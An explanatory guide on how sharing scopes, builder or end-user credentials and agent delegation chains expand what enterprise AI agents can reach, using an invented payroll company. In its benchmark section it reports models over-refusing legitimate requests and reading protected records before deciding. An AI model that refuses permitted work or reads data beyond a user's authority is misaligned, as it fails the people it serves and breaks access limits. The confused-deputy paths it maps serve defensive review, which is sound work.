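# How sharing and delegation expand what enterprise AI agents can reach

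## What decides what an enterprise AI agent can reach?

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that a company has set up with instructions, data sources and tools to carry out tasks for staff or customers. It might look up a leave balance, draft a reply to a supplier or change an address in a customer record. The agent usually gets the access it needs to company systems through an account, which may belong to someone other than the person asking. In that case, anyone who can send the agent a request can use permissions that no administrator gave them.

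Two settings determine how far sharing and delegation extend an enterprise AI agent's reach. One is the agent's sharing scope, meaning the people, channels and other agents that may use or edit it. The other is the list of agents and automated workflows it may call. Both pass on access the agent already has, which depends on how it was built.

### The parts of an agent

Enterprise agent products use different terms for much the same parts. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for making agents, the builder is the person who creates and configures the agent (Microsoft says "maker" or "author"). The builder writes instructions in ordinary prose that describe the agent's job and its limits, then adds data sources, which Microsoft calls knowledge. These can be websites, uploaded documents, database tables or folders in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Tools let the agent act as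 well as search, for example by querying a payroll system, updating a ticket or sending a message. Many tools come from connectors, which are ready-made links to particular outside services. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, people can use the finished agent on a website, in a mobile app, in Microsoft Teams or in other channels. A trigger, such as a schedule or an outside event, can also start the agent without anyone typing a message.

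A workflow, which Microsoft calls an "agent flow", is a simpler automation that runs a fixed sequence of steps. A person, a schedule, another automated event or an agent can start it.

During a run, the host software around the model gives it the request, the instructions and a description of each tool. The model writes a structured call, such as "look up salary, employee 2731". According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the host software then executes the call and returns the result, which may shape what the model does next. The login happens when the call is executed, with whatever credentials that tool's connection uses.

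Instructions affect which call the model writes, but the payroll system accepts or rejects that call based on the connection's credentials. An instruction such as "only discuss pay dates" therefore doesn't change the connection's access to salary records.

### An invented company

Imagine a company with 5,000 employees and three pieces of automation.

The payroll agent can read all 5,000 salary records but has no tool for changing them. The payroll manager built it and connected it to the payroll system with her own account. The 12 payroll staff who may use the agent can also open any salary record directly in the payroll system, so for now it saves them time but gives them no new access.

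Every employee may use the HR help agent, which answers questions about who works where. It reads only the public staff directory, which lists names, job titles, and office phone numbers.

The third piece is a workflow that takes a recipient, a subject line and some text, and sends an email from the company's address. None of the three can call another yet.

### Whose permissions stand behind a connection

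With *builder's credentials*, a connection acts with the builder's permissions, whoever is using the agent. Microsoft recommends this for low-risk lookups, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code. Everyone should get the same answer to such a lookup, and requiring a sign-in would only inconvenience users.

With *end-user credentials*, the connection acts with the permissions of the person using the agent. An employee who asks for documents about a project signs in to SharePoint and gets back only what her own account can open. The sign-in prompt is intended, though builders sometimes mistake it for a fault. *Copilot Extensibility FAQ’s*, a guide for NHS staff, explains that a shared agent keeps asking colleagues to approve access to SharePoint so that each person's own permissions apply.

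An *agent identity* is an account that belongs to the agent and has its own permissions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent sending email from its own mailbox. A job that sends reminders overnight would also work this way, since no employee is there to sign in. The name can mislead, because Microsoft's agent identities can also act for a user. In that mode, according to Microsoft, the service exchanges the user's sign-in token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. The agent can then reach only what the user can access and has agreed to let it access, so in terms of access this is a case of end-user credentials.

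The payroll agent has a tool that takes an employee number and returns a salary. Suppose a warehouse supervisor can use the agent but is allowed to see only her own salary, and she types in a colleague's number. If the agent uses the payroll manager's credentials, the payroll system receives a request from the manager's account and returns the record. If the agent uses the supervisor's credentials, the system receives a request from her account and refuses it. If the agent has its own identity, the result depends on what access an administrator gave that account. If that account can read every salary, she can too, through the agent. The tool, the instructions and the words she typed are the same in all three cases. Microsoft writes in a security post about common misconfigurations that when an agent uses its builder's credentials, every user "inherits the maker's permissions".

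Administrators can ban builder's credentials, the riskier option, but Microsoft allows both builder's and end-user credentials by default. Tools in Copilot Studio normally start on end-user credentials, and a builder who changes this gets a warning, although the security post mentions certain tools that default to builder's credentials. Under a ban, agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail, because every tool call needs a live user to sign in.

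An agent can reach some data without a credential. Microsoft's table of data sources lists the authentication for uploaded documents as "None", whereas SharePoint and Dataverse (Microsoft's business database) rely on the sign-in of the person asking. If the builder uploads a salary spreadsheet from a laptop, it is therefore open to everyone who can use the agent. If the builder instead keeps the spreadsheet in SharePoint and connects the agent to it there, the agent checks the current user's permission with SharePoint before answering, according to Microsoft.

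### Reach as a set of triples

Reach means all the data a requester can obtain and all the actions a requester can cause through an agent, directly or through what it calls. The requester is the person whose message or task started the run. It is easiest to handle reach as a set of triples of the form (person, resource, action). In the invented company:

- (payroll clerk, salary record 2731, read) is in the payroll agent's reach.
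- (warehouse supervisor, salary record 2731, read) is not, because she cannot use the agent.
- (payroll clerk, salary record 2731, change) is not, because the agent has no tool that writes to the records.

This is close to how security researchers already write down permissions. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, gives each party a set of (object, right) pairs. Write P(x) for the pairs that account x holds, T for the pairs that a given tool is able to request, and U for the people who may use the agent. For each person u in U, the tool adds the triple (u, r, a) under these conditions:

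- on builder's credentials, when (r, a) is in both T and P(builder);
- on end-user credentials, when (r, a) is in both T and P(u);
- on an agent identity, when (r, a) is in both T and P(agent).

The condition depends on the requester's own permissions, P(u), only under end-user credentials. Under the builder's credentials or an agent identity, everyone in U gets the same pairs, whether they are the head of payroll or a new temp. The agent's full reach is the union of these triples over all its tools and data sources, plus anything it can reach through the agents and workflows it calls.

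Triples omit some of the conditions on what a person may do. Zhao and Lin (2026) point out in *DEPUTYBENCH* that permission often depends on approvals, consent, ownership or the current version of a policy. For example, a clerk may be allowed to pay an invoice only after somebody has verified the bank details. The triple (clerk, invoice, pay) records only that the systems would let the payment through, which is the right thing to record for judging exposure.

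An agent's reach also depends on its configuration, so an activity log cannot establish it. Suppose payroll staff have used their agent for a year and asked only about pay dates. The log contains no salary lookups, but the agent can still reach every salary record. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the same point about testing. An agent might not use its excessive access during a normal run, so they want evaluations to cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour that testers observed.

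Microsoft gives a good example of the gap. Someone on a support team builds a help desk agent, connects it to an internal database to improve its answers, and turns off sign-in because they assume only colleagues will use it. Although the example involves no attack or leak, the agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations on Microsoft's list.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has called the underlying fault the "confused deputy" problem since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also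 held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user and from its licence, but no way to specify which it was using to open a particular file. He preferred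 a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so a user who wants output in a file has to hand over a permission that the user holds.

A confused deputy is a program whose legitimate authority can be used on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Proof-of-Continuity* breaks the event into four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. This could happen for every triple (u, r, a) in an agent's reach where (r, a) is missing from P(u).

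None of the four conditions requires bad intent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signed-in employee who types "show me all employee salaries". The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does. If the agent runs the query, the employee has bypassed the access rules, whether they were snooping or preparing a budget.

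Agents that take requests in ordinary language are more exposed than Hardy's compiler was. The compiler accepted a file name in one known place, and a programmer could, with effort, find every line of code that wrote to a file. A request to an agent can name or describe, anywhere in its text, any resource the agent's tools can reach, and the model works out which calls to make as it goes. Models also tend to assume that the requester has the authority to ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to training, which generally does not teach models to question a user's authority.

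The system that receives the agent's call can do little to compensate for this. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who asked, the actor that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be distinct. When the agent runs on its builder's credentials, the payroll system receives a valid request from the payroll manager's account, and nothing in the request shows that a warehouse supervisor is behind it.

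In tests by Zhao and Lin, AI models did not reliably check for themselves whether a request was permissible. The tests used 100 office tasks, each in two versions. Both versions have the same tools and policies and, in nearly all of the tasks, the same request, but a record in the company's systems makes the request permissible in one version and impermissible in the other. A model passes a pair only if it does no harm in the forbidden version and finishes the work in the permitted one. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. Two Gemini 4 configurations opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. Two GPT-6.2 configurations seldom did that, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. Scores would probably be higher on everyday office work, since Zhao and Lin used trial runs to make these tasks harder.

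Most of the violations (78.3%) were premature reads of protected records, which happened before the agent made any decision. In a typical case, an agent asked to pay an invoice fetches the payment policy and the recipient's confidential bank record at the same time, finds that the recipient has failed verification, and correctly refuses to pay. A review of only the final answer would count this as a success, even though the agent had already read the bank record.

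On a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, but not what the results would be. Success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, rose to at least 97.2% for every model. Good instructions can evidently help a lot, at least with the checks that a builder thinks to write down. Zhao and Lin still treat the model's judgement as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement, and the salary tool illustrates why. When the tool uses the end user's credentials, the payroll system refuses the supervisor whatever the model has concluded about her.

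## How does sharing an agent change what people can reach?

Sharing an agent lets more people use it. What they can reach through it depends on whose credentials its tools use, so opening an agent to the whole company can be harmless, or it can let every employee look up every salary.

### The payroll calculation

The payroll agent can only look up salaries, so we can measure its reach by counting the pairs of a person and a salary record that person can read.

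At first, only the 12 payroll staff may use the agent. Each of them can read all 5,000 records through it, which makes 12 × 5,000 = 60,000 person-record pairs. The staff already had all of this access.

If the payroll manager gets tired of emails about pay dates and opens the agent to all 5,000 employees while leaving it on her own credentials, the number of pairs rises to 5,000 × 5,000 = 25,000,000.

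The payroll system permits only 64,988 of the 25,000,000 possible pairs of employee and salary record. The 12 payroll staff may each read all 5,000 records (60,000 pairs), and the other 4,988 employees may each read only their own (4,988 pairs). In the remaining 24,935,012 pairs, or 99.7% of the total, the shared agent gives an employee a salary that the payroll system would not show them directly.

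On end-user credentials, reach would stop at 64,988 however widely the manager shared the agent.

| People who may use the agent | Pairs they are entitled to | Reach on end-user credentials | Reach on builder's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 payroll staff | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| The same 12 and one warehouse supervisor | 60,001 | 60,001 | 65,000 |
| All 5,000 employees | 64,988 | 64,988 | 25,000,000 |

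The problem is easy to miss at launch. While only payroll staff use the agent, both settings let them read the same records, so their tests would show no difference. When the warehouse supervisor becomes the thirteenth user, an agent running on the builder's credentials gives the supervisor access to 5,000 records, 4,999 of which are other people's.

In the notation used earlier for triples, the excess on builder's credentials is a sum over every person u in U. Each person adds the number of permissions that are in both T and P(builder) but not in P(u). That number is zero for a payroll clerk and 4,999 for everybody else. An agent identity gives the same total if its account can read every salary. The manager can reduce the excess by sharing the agent with fewer people who lack the access, or by giving the connection less access.

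The count measures what people could look up, and nobody will actually look up 25 million salaries. It also weights all records equally, although a single lookup of a colleague's pay during a dispute might do more damage than a thousand idle lookups.

### From named colleagues to anyone with a link

A new agent in Copilot Studio is initially shared with no one, according to Microsoft. Its builder can then let others chat with it. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* lists three audiences: named individuals, security groups (lists of accounts that administrators maintain) and everyone in the organisation.

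A builder who shares an agent with named individuals knows who has access, but somebody else may control who belongs to a group. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a guide to the agents companies build and share in ChatGPT, explains that new members of a group automatically receive its agent access and that administrators manage membership separately from the agent's sharing settings. Suppose the payroll manager shares her agent with a group called "Payroll", and an administrator later adds two temps so that they receive the team's announcements. If the agent runs on the builder's credentials, the temps gain 10,000 pairs even though nobody has changed the agent.

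Removing a person's access can also take more than one step. In OpenAI's product, someone who has access from several sources gets the highest level that any of them gives. An employee removed from one group still has access if she also has an individual invitation, or if the agent is open to the whole workspace.

OpenAI also offers a link that works for anyone in the organisation, and a listing in the company's directory of agents. The link gives the whole company permission to use the agent, and any colleague can forward it, even though it can feel private when only a few people have received it. For the payroll agent, both options give 25,000,000 pairs when the agent runs on the builder's credentials. The directory listing mainly makes people more likely to find the agent and try it.

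Some sharing screens also change people's permissions on the data. Microsoft's *How to share your agent*, which covers agents made in Copilot Chat, recommends sharing with specific users when an agent draws on SharePoint files, because the builder can then share the files automatically. These agents respect each user's own access, but sharing the files expands that access, and users can then open the files without the agent too. End-user credentials limit an agent to its user's permissions, so they don't protect against a step that expands those permissions.

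The widest sharing setting requires no sign-in, so anyone with the link can use the agent, including people outside the company, and the builder can no longer tell how many people have access. The agent also can't apply each user's permissions, because it can't identify the user. According to Microsoft, such agents exist because builders turned sign-in off for testing and never turned it back on, or thought it was optional.

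### Chat channels can decide the credentials

Making an OpenAI agent available in Slack, the workplace chat service, restricts the builder's choice of credentials. For each app an agent connects to, a builder in ChatGPT can choose an "end-user account", where each person signs in, or an "agent-owned account", where everyone uses one shared connection. Before the agent can work in Slack, the builder has to switch every app to a shared connection. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), this is because Slack can't pause a run while each person who calls the agent signs in. Runs there therefore generally rely on shared connections or on ones that the builder configured.

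Suppose the payroll agent is open to all 5,000 employees in ChatGPT and uses end-user credentials, so its reach is 64,988 pairs. The manager then adds it to a Slack channel that every employee has joined and, to make it work there, connects the payroll system through her own account. Anyone in the channel can now look up any salary. Reach rises to 25,000,000 pairs, even though the same people use the agent.

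An "agent-owned" connection can still act with its builder's permissions if the builder connects a personal account. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account, which belongs to a program, and warns that other people may be able to trigger actions through a personal one. For builders who use a personal account anyway, OpenAI suggests using a trusted channel that contains only employees and limiting what the connection can do.

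OpenAI keeps an agent's memory separate for each user in ChatGPT, but in Slack the agent has one memory for each channel. Something one channel member tells the agent could therefore turn up in an answer to another.

Copilot Studio similarly limits the channels where users can sign in to an agent's tools. Microsoft lists Teams, SharePoint and custom websites as supported, and mobile apps and the demonstration website as unsupported. Builders who want an agent in a mobile app to use tools that require a login therefore have a reason to use a credential other than the user's own.

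### Using an agent and editing it

People who can only use an agent are limited to the tools its builder gave it, while editors can change the agent itself. In Copilot Studio, co-authors can edit, configure, share and publish an agent, but they can't delete it. One careless co-author can therefore both add a tool and widen the audience. Microsoft lets builders give editing rights to individuals but not to security groups.

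OpenAI allows a whole group to have editing rights, but it reserves more powers for the owner. Editors can rewrite instructions, add files, configure supported apps, publish new versions and invite individual colleagues to chat. They can't open the agent to the whole workspace or give anyone else editing rights. While an agent is live in Slack, only the owner can add or update its apps, which makes sense because everyone in the channel shares those connections.

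OpenAI's "Can chat" level lets even ordinary users view an agent's configuration, including its instructions and tools. If a builder pastes a confidential pay scale into the instructions, every user can see it.

Sharing an agent can also expose users' data to its editors. Anyone who can edit an agent in Notion, a workplace documents app, can read every chat people have had with it, according to the company's guide *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*. If employees ask an HR agent about sick leave or a grievance, its editors can read those questions. Copilot Studio has a separate role for reading transcripts, which only administrators have by default. Microsoft suggests considering whether the people who get this role have had privacy training.

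The same role name can mean different things on different screens. In the sharing limits that administrators set for Copilot Studio, a "viewer" is someone who can chat with the agent. Microsoft's *Agent Sharing amongst makers* (2026) describes a feature, launched in October, in which an "Agent Viewer" is a fellow builder who can see only the agent's analytics and evaluations. A reviewer who reads "40 viewers" on a form should ask whether those people can chat with the agent or only see its analytics and evaluations.

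### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a list of ten mistakes they had seen in companies' agents:

1. The builder has shared the agent with the entire organisation or with broad groups.
2. The agent requires no sign-in.
3. It sends its own web requests in risky ways, for example to services that already have a ready-made connector with identity checks.
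4. It can email outside addresses, or recipients that the model chooses during the run.
5. Unused agents, tools or connections remain in place.
6. Tools run on the builder's credentials.
7. Someone has written passwords or access keys into the agent's configuration.
8. The agent has tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to outside data and services, and nobody reviews them.
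9. The model decides which tools to call, but the builder has given it no instructions.
10. The agent's owner has left the company or has a disabled account.

Sharing an agent broadly or not requiring sign-in lets more people use it. If the agent runs on its builder's credentials or stored passwords, those people can act through it with permissions they may not have themselves. Web requests, email and MCP tools let the agent do more for any user, and missing instructions make it harder to predict which of those tools it will use.

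Three of these faults appear in Microsoft's description of its help desk agent: it is shared internally, it requires no sign-in, and an MCP tool connects it to the database. Microsoft adds that security teams rarely get an alert when somebody creates an agent like this.

The researchers say they see these mistakes repeatedly, but they give no figures, so the list doesn't show how common each one is. It also gives a separate search for each mistake, which a security team can run in Microsoft Defender. The payroll calculation suggests comparing the results. A search for agents open to the whole organisation would find the HR help agent, which is harmless because it reads only the public staff directory. A search for agents that use their builder's credentials would find the payroll agent at launch, when its 12 users are all entitled to the data and it gives nobody extra access. After the manager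 opens the payroll agent to everyone, both searches would find it. Agents that appear in both searches are the ones to look at first.

### Which credentials a tool starts with

Accounts conflict on whose credentials Copilot Studio uses by default. In its security post, Microsoft treats end-user credentials as the norm, with exceptions. But Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that a tool's connection uses the creator's credentials by default.

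Microsoft's documentation for the individual types of tool resolves most of this:

| Tool or trigger | Credentials at the start | Can the builder change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and workflows | End-user | Yes, with a warning before publishing |
| MCP tools | End-user | Yes |
| Computer use | Builder's | Yes |
| Event triggers | Builder's | No, except in a newer version in preview |

According to Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools*, a connector asks each user for credentials unless the builder sets it to use the builder's own. In a January 2026 thread on a Microsoft help forum, a builder had connected an agent to ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, and wanted colleagues to get answers through his own read-only access. To allow this, he had to turn on a setting called "maker-provided credentials."

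The computer use tool lets an agent operate a Windows machine by clicking and typing. In its preview documentation, Microsoft lists builder's credentials as the default and warns that anyone using a shared agent can act with the original author's access on that machine. The tool can operate any program the account can open, so it is much harder to list everything it can reach than it is for a salary lookup.

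Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* says that event triggers, such as one that starts an agent when a file arrives, can use only the agent author's credentials. It warns that users of a published agent might be able to access information or cause actions through those credentials. A newer kind of trigger can run on end-user credentials instead. Itelio, an IT company that republishes Microsoft's notices, gave 30 July 2026 as the date of the new trigger's public preview. Triggers made the older way still work as before.

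Maxwell-Stewart is therefore right about computer use and older event triggers, but wrong about ordinary connectors as Microsoft now documents them. His wider point still holds where a builder has switched an agent to use the builder's own access. Once that agent is available in Teams, a user with few permissions can use the builder's access through it.

For MCP tools, the label "end-user credentials" may overstate how much access is limited. StackOne, a company that sells software for connecting agents to business systems, points out that the setting covers only the sign-in to the MCP server, the program between the agent and the final system. If an employee signs in to the server as herself, but the server queries the payroll system through one shared account with full access, Copilot Studio would still show end-user credentials. Reach would still be 25,000,000 pairs unless the server did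 its own checks. A reviewer therefore has to find out which account the server uses to query the payroll system.

Sharing an agent also gives people a reason to drop safe defaults, because the agent often fails for its new users. It works when the builder tests it with her own accounts, but her colleagues get sign-in prompts, or errors from systems where they have no account. Microsoft suggests fixing this with a service account, a shared connection for the whole environment, or individual sign-in. The first two quickly end the complaints, but they give every user the same access, which can move an agent from the middle column of the payroll table to the right-hand one.

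A shared agent can also fail for other people when it calls agents that haven't been shared with them. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes a demonstration that works for its builder, who owns every part, but fails for the team because sharing the main agent doesn't share the agents connected to it. The builder has to share each connected agent separately and check its credentials.

### What administrators can restrict

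Administrators can limit the audience, the credentials or the combination of the two.

Microsoft's sharing limits restrict who builders can share an agent with. They apply in "managed environments", which are areas of a company's Microsoft system with extra administrative controls. An administrator can stop builders from adding editors, stop them from adding viewers, forbid sharing with groups, or set a maximum number of viewers. The maximum, which is 20 in Microsoft's sample script, is available only if sharing with groups is forbidden. Microsoft still labels the rules for agents a preview, though one it considers ready for production.

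A limit of 20 people would cap the reach of the payroll agent on builder's credentials at 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 pairs. If the 20 people are the payroll staff and eight others, 39,992 of those pairs exceed what they are entitled to. That is far fewer than 24.9 million, but the eight others can still read everyone's pay because the limit restricts only how many people have access, regardless of who they are.

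The limits don't cover agents that work without sign-in, which are the most exposed. A new limit also doesn't remove anyone who already has access. If an agent exceeds the limit, its builder can only reduce its sharing until it complies. Microsoft says new limits can take up to an hour to take effect.

A separate control, also in preview, lets administrators forbid agents that don't require sign-in. If they do, any published agent without sign-in stops responding to users until its builder fixes it. Microsoft's option names are easy to misread because "No authentication" permits all agents, including anonymous ones, while "Allow all supported authentication methods" blocks anonymous agents.

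itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite* describes a setting for agents made in the simpler version of Copilot Studio. It determines who may share an agent with the entire organisation. The default is all users, but the setting can be changed to a list of approved people or to no users.

An administrator can also block builder's credentials, which immediately switches all tools for all agents in the affected environments to end-user credentials, including workflows that agents use as tools. The payroll agent's reach would fall from 25,000,000 pairs to 64,988 without anyone editing its sharing list. Microsoft advises preparing users first, since they will suddenly see sign-in prompts. The block also stops agents that run with no user present, so a company might apply it only to environments that hold sensitive, shared agents.

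Microsoft first scheduled this block for general availability on 30 October 2025, according to a notice that itelio republished. A later notice put the date at 25 August 2026. The block remains off by default.

Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a check on both audience and credentials, which prevents builders from sharing agents and workflows that rely on unsafe identities, such as the builder's own credentials. The payroll manager could still use her account to build and test, but the check would stop her from sharing the result. Copilot Studio already warns builders before they publish an agent with the builder's credentials, organisation-wide sharing or no sign-in, but they can publish anyway.

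Microsoft set the public preview for 24 July 2026, according to itelio, with checks at the design, publishing and sharing stages. The roadmap listed general availability for September 2026 but still marked the feature as in development. Since the block on builder's credentials arrived so late, administrators should confirm that the check works in their own environment before relying on it. They can test it by trying to share a dummy agent that runs on builder's credentials.

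OpenAI applies a similar restriction through roles. Administrators decide separately who may use agents, build them, publish them to the company directory, and publish them with shared or personal connections. A company could let every employee publish agents that require each user to sign in, but let only a few trained builders publish agents with shared connections. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use an agent published with its creator's connection may be able to access data or perform actions as the creator.

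Builders of OpenAI agents can also limit what a connection does. By default, an agent asks for approval before it sends, edits or deletes anything in a connected app. This helps catch the agent's mistakes, but does little to stop people from reaching too much through the agent if they can approve their own requests. "Action constraints" go further by limiting what the agent may request, such as letting it email only one domain or read only one document, but they don't filter the results. In OpenAI's example, a rule stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but another permitted search can still return an email that contains it. Similarly, a rule against questions about executives would be weak for the payroll agent, because a permitted lookup by employee number could return an executive's salary.

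### When broad sharing is safe

Narrow sharing has drawbacks too. An employee who can't use a colleague's agent may build her own. If ten departments each build an agent to answer questions about leave, the company has ten sets of instructions to update and ten sets of connections to review. A single shared agent would need only one correction when the policy changes. OpenAI promotes its workspace agents on these grounds, as a way to turn repeated work into something a whole team can use.

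Sometimes a team shares an agent specifically to give people information they couldn't otherwise reach. Notion gives the example of BudgetBot, which a finance team builds to answer questions about spending and approvals. The team gives the agent access to private pages that department leads can't open, then lets the leads use it. They can ask BudgetBot about those pages and get anything from a summary to the full text. Notion's custom agents have their own permissions and inherit none from their builders or users, so the finance team chooses which pages BudgetBot can read.

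This is a reasonable way to run a finance team, provided its members understand that sharing BudgetBot amounts to sharing the pages. If the team removes a department lead from a private page, she may still get its contents through the agent. If BudgetBot can edit a page, she can tell it to make changes there. As a safeguard, Notion lists the agent in a page's sharing menu alongside the people who have access, and the page's owner can remove it there without having any rights over the agent.

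An agent is safe to share broadly if everyone who can use it is already allowed to do whatever it can do for them, or if the data's owner has decided to allow it. The HR help agent meets this test with any type of credentials because all 5,000 employees are already allowed to read the staff directory. An agent that uses end-user credentials meets it if the final system checks each person's permissions.

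An agent with its own account meets the test only if the account can't open anything that the least privileged person in the audience isn't allowed to see. Copilot Studio is making such accounts easier to set up. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (November 2026) describes supported agents that have their own Microsoft 365 account with limited permissions. An agent that answers questions about leave could have an account that opens only the folder of leave policies. If someone later gives that account access to individual leave records, everyone who uses the agent gains access to them too.

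The payroll manager only wanted to stop the emails about pay dates, which are the same for everyone. She could list the dates on a page that all staff may read and connect that page to a separate agent with no salary tool. All 5,000 employees could then ask that agent about pay dates, and the payroll agent could stay limited to its 12 users.

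## How does calling another agent or workflow extend reach further?

Limiting the payroll agent to 12 people protects salaries only if no agent with a wider audience can call it. When one agent passes a task to another agent or a workflow, which is called *delegation*, it can give its users whatever that agent or workflow can read or do. A *delegation chain* runs from the requester through each agent or workflow to the system that returns the data or carries out the action.

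Companies have sensible reasons to build chains of agents. According to Microsoft, an agent may start to choose badly once it has more than 30 to 40 tools, topics and other agents to pick from, so builders split large agents up. Reuse also saves work, because one team can set up an agent that sends official emails and other teams can call it. Microsoft also suggests using a separate agent for a task that needs different access controls from the main agent. If builders follow this advice, the second agent will often have sensitive permissions that the first one lacks.

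### A handoff, step by step

Suppose the HR help agent can call the payroll agent, and an employee asks it what her next payslip will come to.

A builder normally sets up the connection in advance, so the model can choose only from agents that the builder has added. In Copilot Studio, the builder picks from existing agents. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, the builder writes the second agent's identifier into the first agent's configuration file, as Microsoft's *Connect to other agents from a declarative agent* explains. Copilot Studio can also connect to agents hosted elsewhere through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents. According to Microsoft's *Connect an agent available over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol*, the builder enters the outside agent's web address, and Copilot Studio fills in its name and description from an "agent card" at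 a standard location. Whoever runs the outside agent therefore writes the initial name and description, which determine when the model calls it.

The first agent's model compares the employee's request with the descriptions of the agents it can call. Microsoft 365 Copilot also uses the second agent's name and "conversation starters", which are sample questions for users.

This matching is unreliable. Salesforce's *How to Set Up a Super Agent with Connected Subagents* describes a delivery service's main agent that can call specialists in logistics, accounts and billing. Using descriptions alone, the main agent routed requests correctly about 80% of the time. It would send a customer who complained about a late order and demanded a refund to billing because of the word "refund", even if the order was still on its way and the complaint belonged with logistics. The builder fixed this with a rule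 that checks the order's status.

A description also can't block anyone's access. If the payroll manager writes "for payroll staff only", she only adds a sentence for the model to take into account. Copilot Studio keeps a separate copy of the description in the calling agent. That agent's builder can rewrite the copy, and it doesn't change when the payroll manager edits the original.

The first agent then sends text to the second. By default, Copilot Studio includes the conversation so far, but the builder can clear a box so that the second agent receives only the task. A typical A2A message from Copilot Studio also includes the full chat history. Microsoft 365 Copilot sends only the information the second agent needs for its part of the work. In one demonstration, Gomez connected a coordinating agent to specialist agents for sales, finance and inventory. When he exported the settings, he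 found that all three connections passed on the whole conversation.

Passing the conversation history can expose the requester's own data. If the employee mentioned an illness to the HR help agent before asking about her pay, the payroll agent receives both messages. Microsoft says a connected agent has its own transcripts, so people who review the payroll agent could read about her illness.

The second agent's tools use the credentials its builder chose. If those are end-user credentials, the platform has to pass the employee's sign-in to that agent. In Gomez's demonstration, the specialists' tool calls ran under the signed-in user's connection.

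If the user's sign-in doesn't carry over, the second agent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Surapani and colleagues call this the "transitive delegation problem". As with a builder's account, the final system can't identify who made the request. The second agent may also lack the user's original request, because the first agent may have summarised it or passed on only part of it.

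The second agent usually returns text, which the first agent works into its own answer. Microsoft advises builders to let only the main agent reply to the user, and warns that citations may be lost when the second agent returns its text. The employee could therefore see a salary figure without its source. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, she would still get a prompt to confirm certain calls the second agent makes to other services, but she wouldn't see its interactive cards, which go to the first agent.

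A handoff to a workflow is simpler. The model fills in the fields, such as a recipient, a subject line and some text, and the workflow runs its fixed steps. No second model checks whether the request makes sense. A workflow can also include a step that calls another agent, which makes it one link in a longer chain. According to documentation that Gomez cites, that step fails before reaching the second agent if it uses the requester's connection and the requester has no access to the workflow's environment.

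### Reach as a graph

We can draw all of this as a graph whose nodes are people, agents, workflows, credentials and resources. It has four kinds of arrow:

- from a person to each agent or workflow that the person may start;
- from an agent or workflow to each one that it may call;
- from an agent or workflow to each account that its tools use;
- from an account to each resource that it can read, change or send through.

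A person's reach is everything you can get to by following arrows from that person. Two kinds of arrow depend on who the person is. A tool that uses end-user credentials leads to the requester's own account, which is different for each requester. A call to a second agent may also depend on the requester, because some agents check only which agent is calling, while others also check who made the original request.

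The following steps collect the reach of one person, p. As before, T is the set of permissions a tool can request, and P(x) is the set of permissions account x holds.

1. List every agent and workflow that p may start.
2. Take the next entry, x, from the list. For each of its tools and data sources, find the account it uses, which may be the builder's, the agent's own or p's. Record the triple (p, r, a) for every pair (r, a) that is in both T and P(account).
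3. Add to the list every agent or workflow that x may call and that would accept the call when p is the requester. Leave out any that the list has already included.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Step 3 skips repeats so that the procedure ends even if two agents can call each other. Uploaded files that need no credential are added directly to p's reach. If a handoff doesn't carry over p's sign-in, the later steps have to use the account that replaces it. The procedure may then need to visit an agent a second time, because the agent can receive requests under more than one account.

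People with the same access get the same result, so a company with 5,000 employees doesn't need 5,000 separate runs. In the invented company, one run for the payroll staff and one for everybody else would cover nearly everything. Results within each group would differ only for tools that return each person's own records.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The procedure collects the most a person could obtain through the mapped connections, and most runs will obtain less. The model may not choose the second agent or may refuse the request. A user may decline to confirm an action. The final system may require an approval that the triples don't include.

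Routing errors and refusals are weak protection because a person can rephrase the question and try again. They also depend on the model and the exact wording, so a reviewer who relied on them would have to retest them after every change.

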